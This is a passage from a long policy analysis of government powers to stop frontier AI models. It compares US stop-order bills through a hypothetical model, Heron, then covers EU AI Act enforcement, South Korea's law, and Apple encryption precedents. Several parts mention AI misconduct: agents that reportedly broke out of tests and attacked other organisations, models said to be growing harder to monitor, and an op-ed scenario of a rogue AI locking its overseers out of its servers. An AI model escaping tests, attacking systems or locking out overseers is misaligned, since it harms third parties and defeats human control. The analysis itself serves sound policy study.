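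If officials issue a stop order before going to a judge and are wrong, the company and its customers bear the losses, and neither House bill compensates them. Going to a judge first makes mistaken orders less likely, but it doesn't solve the compensation problem, because the federal government, unlike a private litigant, need not post a bond to cover the losses from a mistaken temporary order. If the judge takes too long or wrongly refuses, the people the model harms, who have no lawyer in the case, bear the losses.

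### One emergency under both designs

Heron, the hypothetical model that can exploit flaws in operating systems, has been on sale for four months, and its maker earns $8 billion a year. Just after midnight on a Saturday, a customer tells its Heron agents to update its software, and they start breaking into water utilities' control systems. The company cuts off that customer at hour 3, but at hour 5 another customer's agents start breaking in too. At hour 6 the company and the utilities call the government. The company wants to keep blocking accounts one at a time, while officials want to stop the model. The working times below are guesses, but the deadlines in the order-first column come from Lieu's bill.

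| Hour | Order first, under the AI Kill Switch Act | Court first, under Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | CISA decides that Heron is out of control and consults the other two departments | Commerce officials gather evidence of an imminent catastrophe that nothing milder would prevent |
| 10 | CISA orders the company to stop Heron | Government lawyers start drafting |
| 11 | Heron stops for every customer | The break-ins continue |
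| 16 | CISA checks that Heron is off | The department files its request |
| 18 | Hospitals and banks are using backups, if they have any | A judge hears both sides by telephone |
| 20 | The company prepares its objection | The judge orders a suspension |
| 21 | Heron remains off | Heron stops for every customer |
| 58 | Last chance to ask for reconsideration | The company can appeal |
| 178 | Last moment for CISA to answer; otherwise Heron stays off | The judge may have held a fuller hearing |

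Asking the judge takes ten hours longer. If the agents break into three more utilities an hour, they would reach another 30 in that time. The request could also fail, because at hour 18 the department might be able to prove only $40 million of damage. The judge could accept all of its evidence and still find that this fell short of an imminent $1 billion loss.

Suppose the company was right, and the break-ins stopped at hour 9 when it blocked a last group of accounts. The judge would learn this at hour 18 and refuse the order, so almost nobody would lose service. CISA, by contrast, would have stopped Heron at hour 11, before anyone could be sure the attack was over. Even if the company objected at hour 12, the department could take until hour 132 to answer.

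Either design matters only if the company resists a stop order. Most developers would switch off a model that was attacking water supplies without being ordered to. The harder cases will be more like Fable, where the danger is predicted and the two sides disagree about the prediction.

A compromise would let officials stop a model immediately but end the order automatically unless a judge approved it within, say, 72 hours. National-security wiretaps already work similarly. The attorney general can approve one in an emergency but must apply to a special court within seven days. In the Heron case, officials would have acted at hour 10 and needed a judge's approval by hour 82. This seems better than either bill or Anthropic's draft because it would avoid losing the ten hours and prevent a mistaken order from lasting for weeks.

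### Whether the off switch is a weakness

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, calls the mandated switch a deliberate vulnerability and compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found an exploitable flaw in the chip a year later. The author concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip put secrets at risk, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of services. But attackers who captured the switch could turn off AI that banks and power grids rely on.

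Companies can already shut off the models they host, as Anthropic did worldwide with two of its models in June. Lieu's bill would leave that control with the company, so there would be no government key to steal.

The criticism is much stronger for copies running on customers' own computers. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon partly because Anthropic could not switch off Claude models installed on such computers. Lieu's bill requires a company to be able to stop its covered technology, and has no exception for military copies. Read literally, it might require Anthropic to build the off switch that the Pentagon wrongly accused it of having. The sponsors should exclude such copies or say who would control the switch.

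Another opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people in charge. A switch on those servers would be useless, which is a reason to keep a separate way of cutting the power and to practise using it. The bill does not require drills. Officials writing the rule would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and measures such as moving customers to an earlier model, but would not have to require any backup.

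The CyberScoop article also warns that foreign governments will not want American agents with a remote off switch. Those governments learned in June that Washington could cut them off without any such law, so published criteria might reassure them slightly. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers, because customers will trust agents that can be reliably controlled.

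### Copies that nobody can recall

A stop order does little once a developer has published a model's weights. Lieu's bill is aimed at hosted services, and the department need only consider how a company releases its weights when it updates the definitions. The FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. That would stop a developer from evading an order by renaming the model, but it would not reach someone who had downloaded the weights and was acting independently of the developer.

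Supporters can fairly reply that large models need a lot of computing power, so many users would get them from a few big cloud companies. Stopping those companies would reduce the harm, though it would not stop a determined attacker with his own machines. Lieu's bill could apply to a cloud company that earned $500 million from such models. The FRONTIER Act's stop power covers only developers and people working with them, so an independent host might be exempt. The Act's most useful feature for open models is that it covers development and internal use, when the developer may still have the only copy.

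### Stop orders against opponents

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it might make sense to weaken emergency powers if one did not trust the executive branch, because those powers are the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. Hegseth's designations give Anthropic more reason than most companies to worry about such abuse. The FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the commerce secretary, who sent the June letter.

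The July text has real protections. The secretary must tell Congress about an order within three days, cannot repeat a provisional order on the same facts, and must lift an order once the danger has passed. The text would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe, so a company could sue over an improvised order like Lutnick's. But if an official cited a different ground, such as foreign espionage, the company would have to prove that the risk of catastrophe was a substantial part of the reason for the order. Lieu's bill does not rule out any other way of restricting a model.

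The FRONTIER Act's weakest point is its delay of court review. The July text allows an early lawsuit claiming that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it may not allow one claiming that the secretary used a valid power to punish a company's speech. Anthropic made that kind of claim against the Pentagon and won its first injunction in 17 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, it might have had to wait up to 45 days for court review, and if the secretary had let the provisional order lapse, a court might never have heard the claim.

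## The European Union's powers over foreign AI companies

The European Union's powers to examine and stop AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, while members of the US Congress were still arguing over how to do both. The European Commission, the Union's executive, can now demand a developer's documents, test its models with access to their internal workings, order it to withdraw a model and fine it. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the Commission relies mainly on their wish to sell to some 450 million Europeans. The Commission's powers come from the AI Act of 2024, which covers general-purpose models but leaves military AI to national governments.

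### Companies with no European office

The Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places one on the Union market, wherever the company is based. A developer with its staff in San Francisco and its servers in Oregon must follow them if it offers its chatbot to people in Lisbon, even for free. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer also places its model on the market when it sells its own product with the model built in, even if it keeps the model itself private.

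The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. These developers must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. They have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on sale before 2 August 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The extra time helps frontier developers little because they replace their models so often.

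A developer from outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before selling a model there. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documents and keeps a copy for 10 years. It must give the documents on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence need no representative unless the model presents systemic risk.

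A specialist firm can act as a developer's representative, so the developer needs no staff or property in Europe. The Act's fines for breaking the model rules apply to developers, not their representatives. The Commission therefore has an address and documents, but nobody within reach to punish for the developer's conduct.

A company can stay outside the Act by not selling in Europe. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld from the Union new versions of its Llama model that could handle images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Research and development before release is also exempt, as the European Commission states in its online guidance. The Commission's 2024 document makes an exception for models that a company uses only for internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. A company might therefore come under the Act if it used an unreleased frontier model for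 work in its Dublin office, but almost certainly would not if it used the model only in California.

### Documents, then the model itself

The Commission will usually start with Article 91, which lets it request the technical documents that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. As with American reporting duties, the company writes the answers itself. Complaints from businesses that build on the company's model can help the AI Office check those answers, as can whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

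If a company's documents are not enough, or officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's published text, allows it to demand access through "technical means and tools, including source code". The demand must state its purpose, its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

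Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July 2026, officials may ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logs of the officials' activity, which keeps the test questions secret from the developer. But companies also use logs to notice that someone is copying their weights, so the Commission's own security has to be good while the logs are off.

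The European Commission can demand access to a company's AI model without a judge's permission. The company can ask the Union's courts to annul this, but it must comply in the meantime unless a court suspends the demand. Officials can test the model over the internet from Brussels without entering the company's offices, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

Evaluations need expert staff. In June, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. Christoph (2026) warned in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

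An amending law of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. The delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models. The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, which would include most leading chatbots. For those systems, officials can inspect premises and interview staff, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission could use these powers at a company's Dublin office, but it would need American help to use them in California.

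### Taking a model off the market

*Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. A developer can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and drop the matter. Competition authorities settle many cases this way.

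The AI Act sets no clear standard for withdrawing or recalling a model. Article 93 requires "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission asks a developer to reduce a risk, but it allows a withdrawal or recall wherever "necessary and appropriate". European courts would probably require the measure to be proportionate to the danger. Even so, the AI Act gives the Commission much more discretion than the FRONTIER Act would give the US commerce secretary, who would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

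The July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs grounds for urgency, such as a risk of serious damage to health or safety, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Lutnick needed no evidence that Anthropic had broken a rule when he cut off Fable and Mythos in June 2026. If a similar safeguard failed in Europe, the Commission would first have to argue that the developer had neglected its duty to reduce systemic risk.

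A company could also challenge the emergency power itself. Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, but neither they nor Article 93 mention interim measures. A court might hold that the Commission used procedural rules to give itself a new power. The Commission could reply that keeping a model off the market temporarily is a milder version of the withdrawal that Article 93 already allows. That argument is reasonable, but the July rules refer to orders rather than the requests described in Article 93.

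Like the stop orders proposed in Congress, a withdrawal under Article 93 would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

### A fine on a $50 billion company

The European Commission's published text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, about 11 days of revenue. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with revenue below €500 million.

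The same maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's rules, withholding documents, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model and ignoring a request to withdraw it. A developer therefore can't lower this maximum by hiding evidence. Before fining a developer, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

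If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, or $10 billion a year, the maximum fine would equal less than two months of its European sales, so paying it would be much cheaper than leaving the market. The threat of forced withdrawal should therefore worry a large developer more than the fine, although withdrawal would also deprive European customers of the product. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company obeys, but sets no rate for them, so it is unclear how much pressure they could add.

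The Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the Union. National authorities can enforce a fine against a company's subsidiary, its bank account or money that European customers owe it. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines. A developer that sells through a European subsidiary is therefore exposed to enforcement, while a small Chinese laboratory that only publishes weights online could probably ignore the Commission.

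The political consequences of enforcement may be worse for the Union than the legal ones. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that in July the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. President Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

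### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the Union. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other, which had little to do with defence, covered copyright and training data.

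In October the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations during the summer. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A group of researchers, nonprofits and members of the European Parliament urged governments to support the full range of measures, including evaluations, withdrawal and fines.

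On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies.

The companies have a good defence, since the Act exempts testing before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official accepted this but said the Act applies once a model escapes a test and affects the Union's market. The text doesn't easily support this reading, because the Act's duties begin when a company supplies a model to the market, and a company isn't supplying a model when its agent breaks into a server.

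The Commission would have a better argument if one of the models involved was already on sale in Europe. Its developer would already have been required to assess and reduce the model's risks, and the Commission could argue that a failed test showed it had done this badly. If all the models were unreleased, the Commission would probably need a change in the law, or would have to rely on the developer's wider risk management for the models it does sell.

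### Models for hospitals and armies

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*), whether by an army or a private company. *Recital 24* (Mishcon de Reya), which gives the legislators' reasons, explains that the Union's treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is a better framework for weapons.

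This exclusion covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and does not mention general-purpose models. The word "exclusively" limits it further. The table shows how the exclusion applies to Heron, the hypothetical frontier model from the earlier sections, if its maker sells it to the public in Europe.

| Product | Treatment under the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| Heron itself, which hospitals and the Dutch army both buy | The rules for general-purpose models apply in full, though the Act does not govern the army's military use |
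| A targeting program that the army builds on Heron and uses only in combat | The program is excluded, but Heron's maker keeps its duties for the model |
| The same program, once police start using it to find smugglers | The Act applies to the police version, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose |
| A version of Heron that only the American military can buy | The Act almost certainly does not apply, because nobody supplies this version to the Union market |

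The Commission can therefore examine a model that armies depend on, as long as civilians can buy it too. If the Commission found a systemic risk and had Heron withdrawn, hospitals would have to find another model, but the Dutch army could probably keep using its copy, since the Act does not cover supplying a product solely for military use.

The Commission has no comparable power over AI that a company makes only for armed forces. Each national defence ministry can get information about such AI only through contracts and security clearances. If a ministry buys from an American company, that company's first obligation may be to the US government.

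The limits of the AI Act's national security exclusion are likely to cause disputes, because governments sometimes describe ordinary policing as national security. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when a government made phone companies hand over customers' data to its security services. The AI Act's exclusion is wider, because it also covers private companies acting for a security service. Verfassungsblog, a legal site, suggests that the court could eventually bring the exclusion into line with its earlier rulings.

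### The wait for Mythos

European officials spent much of 2026 trying to get access to Mythos, a restricted model that the American company Anthropic gave to a small group of mostly American companies in April. The only foreign body known to have had access before June was Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested the model before release, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

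By 11 May, the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without any concrete discussion of access to the company's AI models, while OpenAI had offered its model without being asked, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. The EU got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber that month.

Anthropic then offered Mythos to ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, and by 1 June the two were discussing terms. They had yet to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. American officials also had to approve, and had at first resisted giving Mythos to foreign governments because they wanted to preserve the US technological lead, according to a CNBC report in StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. Lutnick's export-control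 letter arrived on 12 June and temporarily stopped all foreign access.

By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after selected partners received it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). It was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Until August the Commission could do little except ask for access. It could not yet compel access under the AI Act, and no European law entitled it to a product that a foreign company had chosen not to sell. It received access 39 days after its new powers took effect. Those powers may have helped, but there is no public evidence that the Commission threatened to use them.

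Since August the Commission has had a stronger position than the negotiations suggested. Anthropic could argue that the Act didn't apply to Mythos 5 if nobody in Europe could buy it, but Fable 5 has the same underlying model and had been back on general sale since 1 July. The Commission could have demanded the same level of access to that model, through Fable, as Anthropic's own staff have, and tested its hacking ability without the safeguards.

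Article 92 allows officials to evaluate a model's risks and its developer's compliance, but it would not have let ENISA use the model to find and repair flaws in European networks, as the agency wanted. The Union needed Anthropic's agreement for that. If the United States had renewed its licence requirement, Anthropic would have had to either break American law or refuse the Commission. If Anthropic had refused, the Commission could have fined it or restricted Fable, but neither would have produced access to the model, and a restriction would have taken Fable away from Europeans.

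Britain got earlier access without such a law. Its institute tests models under voluntary agreements, and its testers are useful to the companies. Good testers may help a government see a model before release more than the power to fine would, as long as the company and its home government are willing to cooperate. The Union's powers matter more without that cooperation.

### South Korea's weaker version

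South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also applies to conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users. Large foreign AI companies without a Korean address, such as those with at least a million daily users in the country, must appoint a local agent. If the agent breaks the law in that role, the government treats the violation as the company's own. This gives companies more reason than the European rules do to choose their agent carefully.

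The Korean science ministry can demand documents when it suspects a violation, and its officials can enter a company's offices to inspect records and equipment. The minister can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. On-site inspection is more prominent in the Korean law than in the European rules for AI models, but it has the same territorial limit, because a company whose only presence in Seoul is its agent has few records there to inspect.

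South Korea's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The European Union's maximum fine for the $50 billion company is about 75,000 times as large. A large developer would comply with the Korean rules mainly to protect its reputation and its relations with the Korean government.

Korea's law has a defence exemption similar to Europe's. It excludes AI that is developed or used only for national defence or security and falls into categories specified by presidential decree. A general-purpose model that both the Korean army and office workers use would therefore normally remain under the civilian law. The decree gives the Korean president some control over the limits of the exemption, whereas in Europe the Court of Justice makes the final decision.

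## Orders to Apple from the United States and Britain

The closest precedents for ordering an AI company to remove a safeguard are two orders to Apple about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 2016 an American judge ordered the company to write software that would weaken the lock on an iPhone. In 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to make itself able to read protected data that customers around the world had stored with it, and the US government objected.

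### The locked phone in San Bernardino

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with police. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone that one of them had used, but did not have the passcode. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses, so investigators did not risk guessing.

On 16 February 2016 federal prosecutors asked for an order against Apple, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted it the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, the order required Apple to remove the auto-erase function and the limit on passcode guesses, which might have meant writing custom software. The FBI could then have tried passcodes by computer at about 80 milliseconds a guess, covering all 10,000 four-digit codes in less than 15 minutes.

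Pym relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. Following that case, judges consider how closely the company is connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it, and whether the government needs its help.

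### Apple's arguments

Apple mainly argued that the decision belonged to Congress. A 1994 law makes telephone carriers build their networks so that police can tap them, but it exempts information services. Lawmakers had discussed extending such duties but had not done so. In its reply brief, Apple (2016) described the All Writs Act as a way to fill small gaps in procedure, such as where a prisoner sleeps when his testimony takes two days. It accused prosecutors of asking a judge to order an operating system that Congress had so far refused to require. An earlier Apple filing, quoted by Fortune (2016), said the government had gone to court to "cut off debate".

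Prosecutors answered that judges could use the Act until Congress expressly took the power away. Congress's failure to pass a bill is weak evidence of what an old law means. Still, Apple's best point was probably that Congress can require companies to build surveillance tools when it wants to, as it did in the 1994 law.

Apple estimated that the software would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). The United States Attorney for the Central District of California urged the judge to enforce the order in *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016). On engineering time alone, prosecutors had the stronger case, because Apple had about 100,000 employees. Apple was more worried that other prosecutors would ask for the same software and that criminals or foreign governments might steal it. The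 FBI's director, James Comey, had told Congress that the question went far beyond one phone.

The parties also disagreed about how close Apple was to the crime. The telephone company in the 1977 case owned the lines the suspects were using, while Apple had sold the phone and no longer had it. Prosecutors replied that an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has approved, so Apple still controlled the software that was blocking the search.

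Finally, Apple argued that the order was compelled speech and "viewpoint discrimination" (quoted by Digital Trends) because the company would have had to write and approve code that it considered dangerous. This argument was weaker than the one about Congress, since the FBI wanted the code for its function and nobody would have read it as Apple's opinion.

### Why there is no precedent

On 21 March, the day before the scheduled hearing, prosecutors told Pym that an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. A week later they said the FBI had unlocked it without Apple, and on 29 March Pym cancelled her order. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that poor communication inside the FBI had delayed the search for outside help, which weakens the claim that only Apple could unlock the phone.

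No American appeals court has decided whether the All Writs Act can force a company to write software that defeats its own security. The closest ruling came in a Brooklyn drug case, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* (Orenstein, 2016). Magistrate Judge Orenstein held that the Act did not permit an order to bypass an iPhone's passcode, and that he would have refused one even if it did. The request was less burdensome than the one in California, because the phone ran older software that Apple could bypass with tools it already had. A magistrate judge's ruling binds no other court, however, and the government dropped its appeal after someone gave it the passcode.

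### Britain's capability notices

Britain's Parliament has answered the question that American courts left open. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the home secretary can give a postal or telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice". The notice requires the company to maintain the ability to help with warrants, which can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. It does not authorise any surveillance.

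The home secretary must consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the likely number of users. She must also find the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, normally a retired senior judge, must approve it. The company must then obey. Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* also forbids the company and its staff to reveal the notice's existence without the home secretary's permission. A notice lapses after two years unless she renews it or adds new requirements.

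A company can ask for a review and need not carry out the disputed part until the review ends. But since 2024 it may not change its service during the review in ways that would make it less able to help.

### A notice for users everywhere

In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly served a notice on Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, its online storage service. Apple normally holds the keys to much of what customers store there and can read it if it receives a warrant. With the setting on, only the customer has the keys, so Apple cannot hand over readable data. The Washington Post reported the notice on 7 February.

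Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. Its support page, *Apple can no longer offer Advanced Data Protection in the United Kingdom to new users*, lists ten kinds of data that lose the option, including backups, photos and notes. Health data, saved passwords, iMessage and FaceTime kept their full protection. Apple could not switch the setting off for British customers who already had it, so it said it would give them time to turn it off themselves.

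Apple could not satisfy an order that applied everywhere by withdrawing a feature in one country. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, planned to hear Apple's challenge on "assumed facts", which allowed public argument about the law without confirming any secret. On those facts, Apple's duties under the order "apply globally", according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. They also covered ordinary iCloud data, for which Apple already has the keys. Police would still have needed a warrant for each investigation.

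Britain intended its capability notices to apply abroad. The Home Office's letter to a member of the House of Lords, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* (2024), stated that the notices already covered conduct outside Britain. British courts can enforce them against foreign companies when the notices concern interception or communications data, such as records of who contacted whom. Apple has shops, staff and millions of customers in Britain, so it could not safely ignore a British judge.

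The British government was expected to argue that it only wanted to keep access it had before Apple changed its encryption. That is a fair argument for access to British suspects' data, but a much weaker one for changing a product used by a customer in Canada, who gains nothing from the access and would bear some of the risk if an attacker found it. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in a Russian case about the messaging service Telegram, that weakening encryption for all users was disproportionate. Britain is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which the court applies.

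### Washington's objection

Apple could not lawfully discuss the notice, but American officials criticised it publicly. President Trump said of the British, "We told them you can't do this", and compared the order to something you hear about with China. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote that a back door into Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025) quotes both statements.

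On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' protected data. In September the Home Office reportedly issued a new notice, limited to British users, and on 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed (Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*).

So diplomacy narrowed the order before any judge had ruled on whether it was lawful. Few companies could count on such help, and a firm from a smaller country would have had to rely on the tribunal or leave Britain. Apple's protection also extended only as far as Washington's interest. Trump's officials had objected on behalf of Americans, and the Financial Times reported in October that they were no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the new notice.

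### The tribunal and the open secret

For nearly two years the Home Office would "neither confirm nor deny" that any notice existed. Such a policy works only if officials apply it every time, because if they denied false reports, people could infer that the reports they didn't deny were true.

The Home Office wanted even the hearing kept off the public list, but Singh and Johnson refused in March 2025. In their April judgment they said an entirely secret hearing would have been "a truly extraordinary step", and they also refused to keep Apple's name and the subject of the case secret. In a separate dispute in February 2026, the information regulator upheld the government's refusal to answer a freedom-of-information request about the notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The exemption it applied covers information linked to the security services and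 requires no proof of harm.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's claim that confirming the notice would damage national security. By then newspapers had cited British officials as sources on the notice. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the Home Office said it had investigated the leaks and identified no government source, but gave no detail. The Home Office had also not assessed whether the 2025 disclosures had done any damage. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, write that the ruling was the first time a British court or tribunal had publicly confirmed a surveillance order against the government's wishes.

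The judgment also describes how the secrecy rule affected Apple's dealings with the American government. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) quote a letter from two members of the US Congress, who said that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but not Congress. This meant that a British ministry was deciding which branches of the American government an American company could talk to.

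The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026, and a separate claim by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty is also pending. The parties expect a full hearing, partly in private, in the first half of 2027. Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable to new users in Britain, as TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports. If the current notice was issued in September 2025, as reported, it will expire in September 2027 unless the home secretary renews or extends it.

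### Emails in Dublin

The United States has also used domestic orders to seek data stored abroad. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails in a suspected drug trafficker's Microsoft account. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin.

Prosecutors said it did not matter that the messages were stored in Ireland, because Microsoft's staff could fetch them without leaving the United States. Microsoft replied that a search of a server in Ireland was a search in Ireland, where American warrants have no force. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York agreed with Microsoft. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the court found no such indication in the 1986 law on stored messages. It reasoned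 that the law protects privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Ireland, where Microsoft would seize the messages.

The ruling respected Irish territory, but because some companies move data between countries automatically, the success of a warrant could depend on where a file was stored at the time. The full court split four to four on whether to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court heard it in February 2018.

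Before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. The act, which became law that March, requires communications and remote-computing providers to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Prosecutors got a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the old case as moot.

The Act also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign police can send orders straight to American companies. The first, with Britain, took effect in October 2022. It bars British officials from targeting Americans or people in the United States, but it does not limit the technical capabilities Britain may require a company to have. By law, these agreements cannot create a duty to decrypt, but they do not stop a foreign government from creating one under its own law. The agreement therefore did not prevent the notice to Apple, and by June 2025 some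 American politicians wanted Congress to close this gap.

### When obeying one country breaks another's law

The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow a demand from American prosecutors that conflicts with foreign law, such as European privacy law. The customer must be neither an American nor living in the United States, and the foreign government must have an agreement under the Act. Ireland had none when the Act passed, so the procedure would not have helped Microsoft in its case over emails stored in Dublin.

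Where the procedure applies, the judge weighs the interests of both countries, the penalties the provider faces abroad, the customer's and the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the data, and whether investigators could get it in a less harmful way. The demand stands unless obeying it would break the foreign law and the interests of justice favour cancelling it.

In other cases American judges use an older balancing test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1987 in a lawsuit over a plane crash in Iowa. The injured people sued two French manufacturers, which objected that a French blocking law made it a crime to hand over evidence outside treaty channels. The Court held that American judges can still order disclosure despite such a law, but should consider the foreign state's interests.

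Courts usually enforce a domestic order even when it conflicts with foreign law, especially in criminal and national-security investigations. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld fines of $50,000 a day on Chinese banks that had withheld records in an inquiry into North Korean finance, although the banks argued that Chinese law barred disclosure. A company that has tried in good faith to comply may still avoid the harshest penalty. In 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a Swiss company should not automatically lose its lawsuit because the Swiss authorities had stopped it from producing documents.

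English judges also balance the competing laws, and look closely at whether the foreign state is likely to prosecute. In 2019 the Court of Appeal required an Iranian bank that was suing the British Treasury to disclose customers' details despite Iranian secrecy law. Under the 2016 surveillance law, a foreign operator given an interception warrant need only take reasonably practicable steps to comply, and judges consider any conflict with local law when deciding what is practicable. But a company that has ignored a capability notice cannot use its lack of the required capability as an excuse.

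### What this would mean for an AI model

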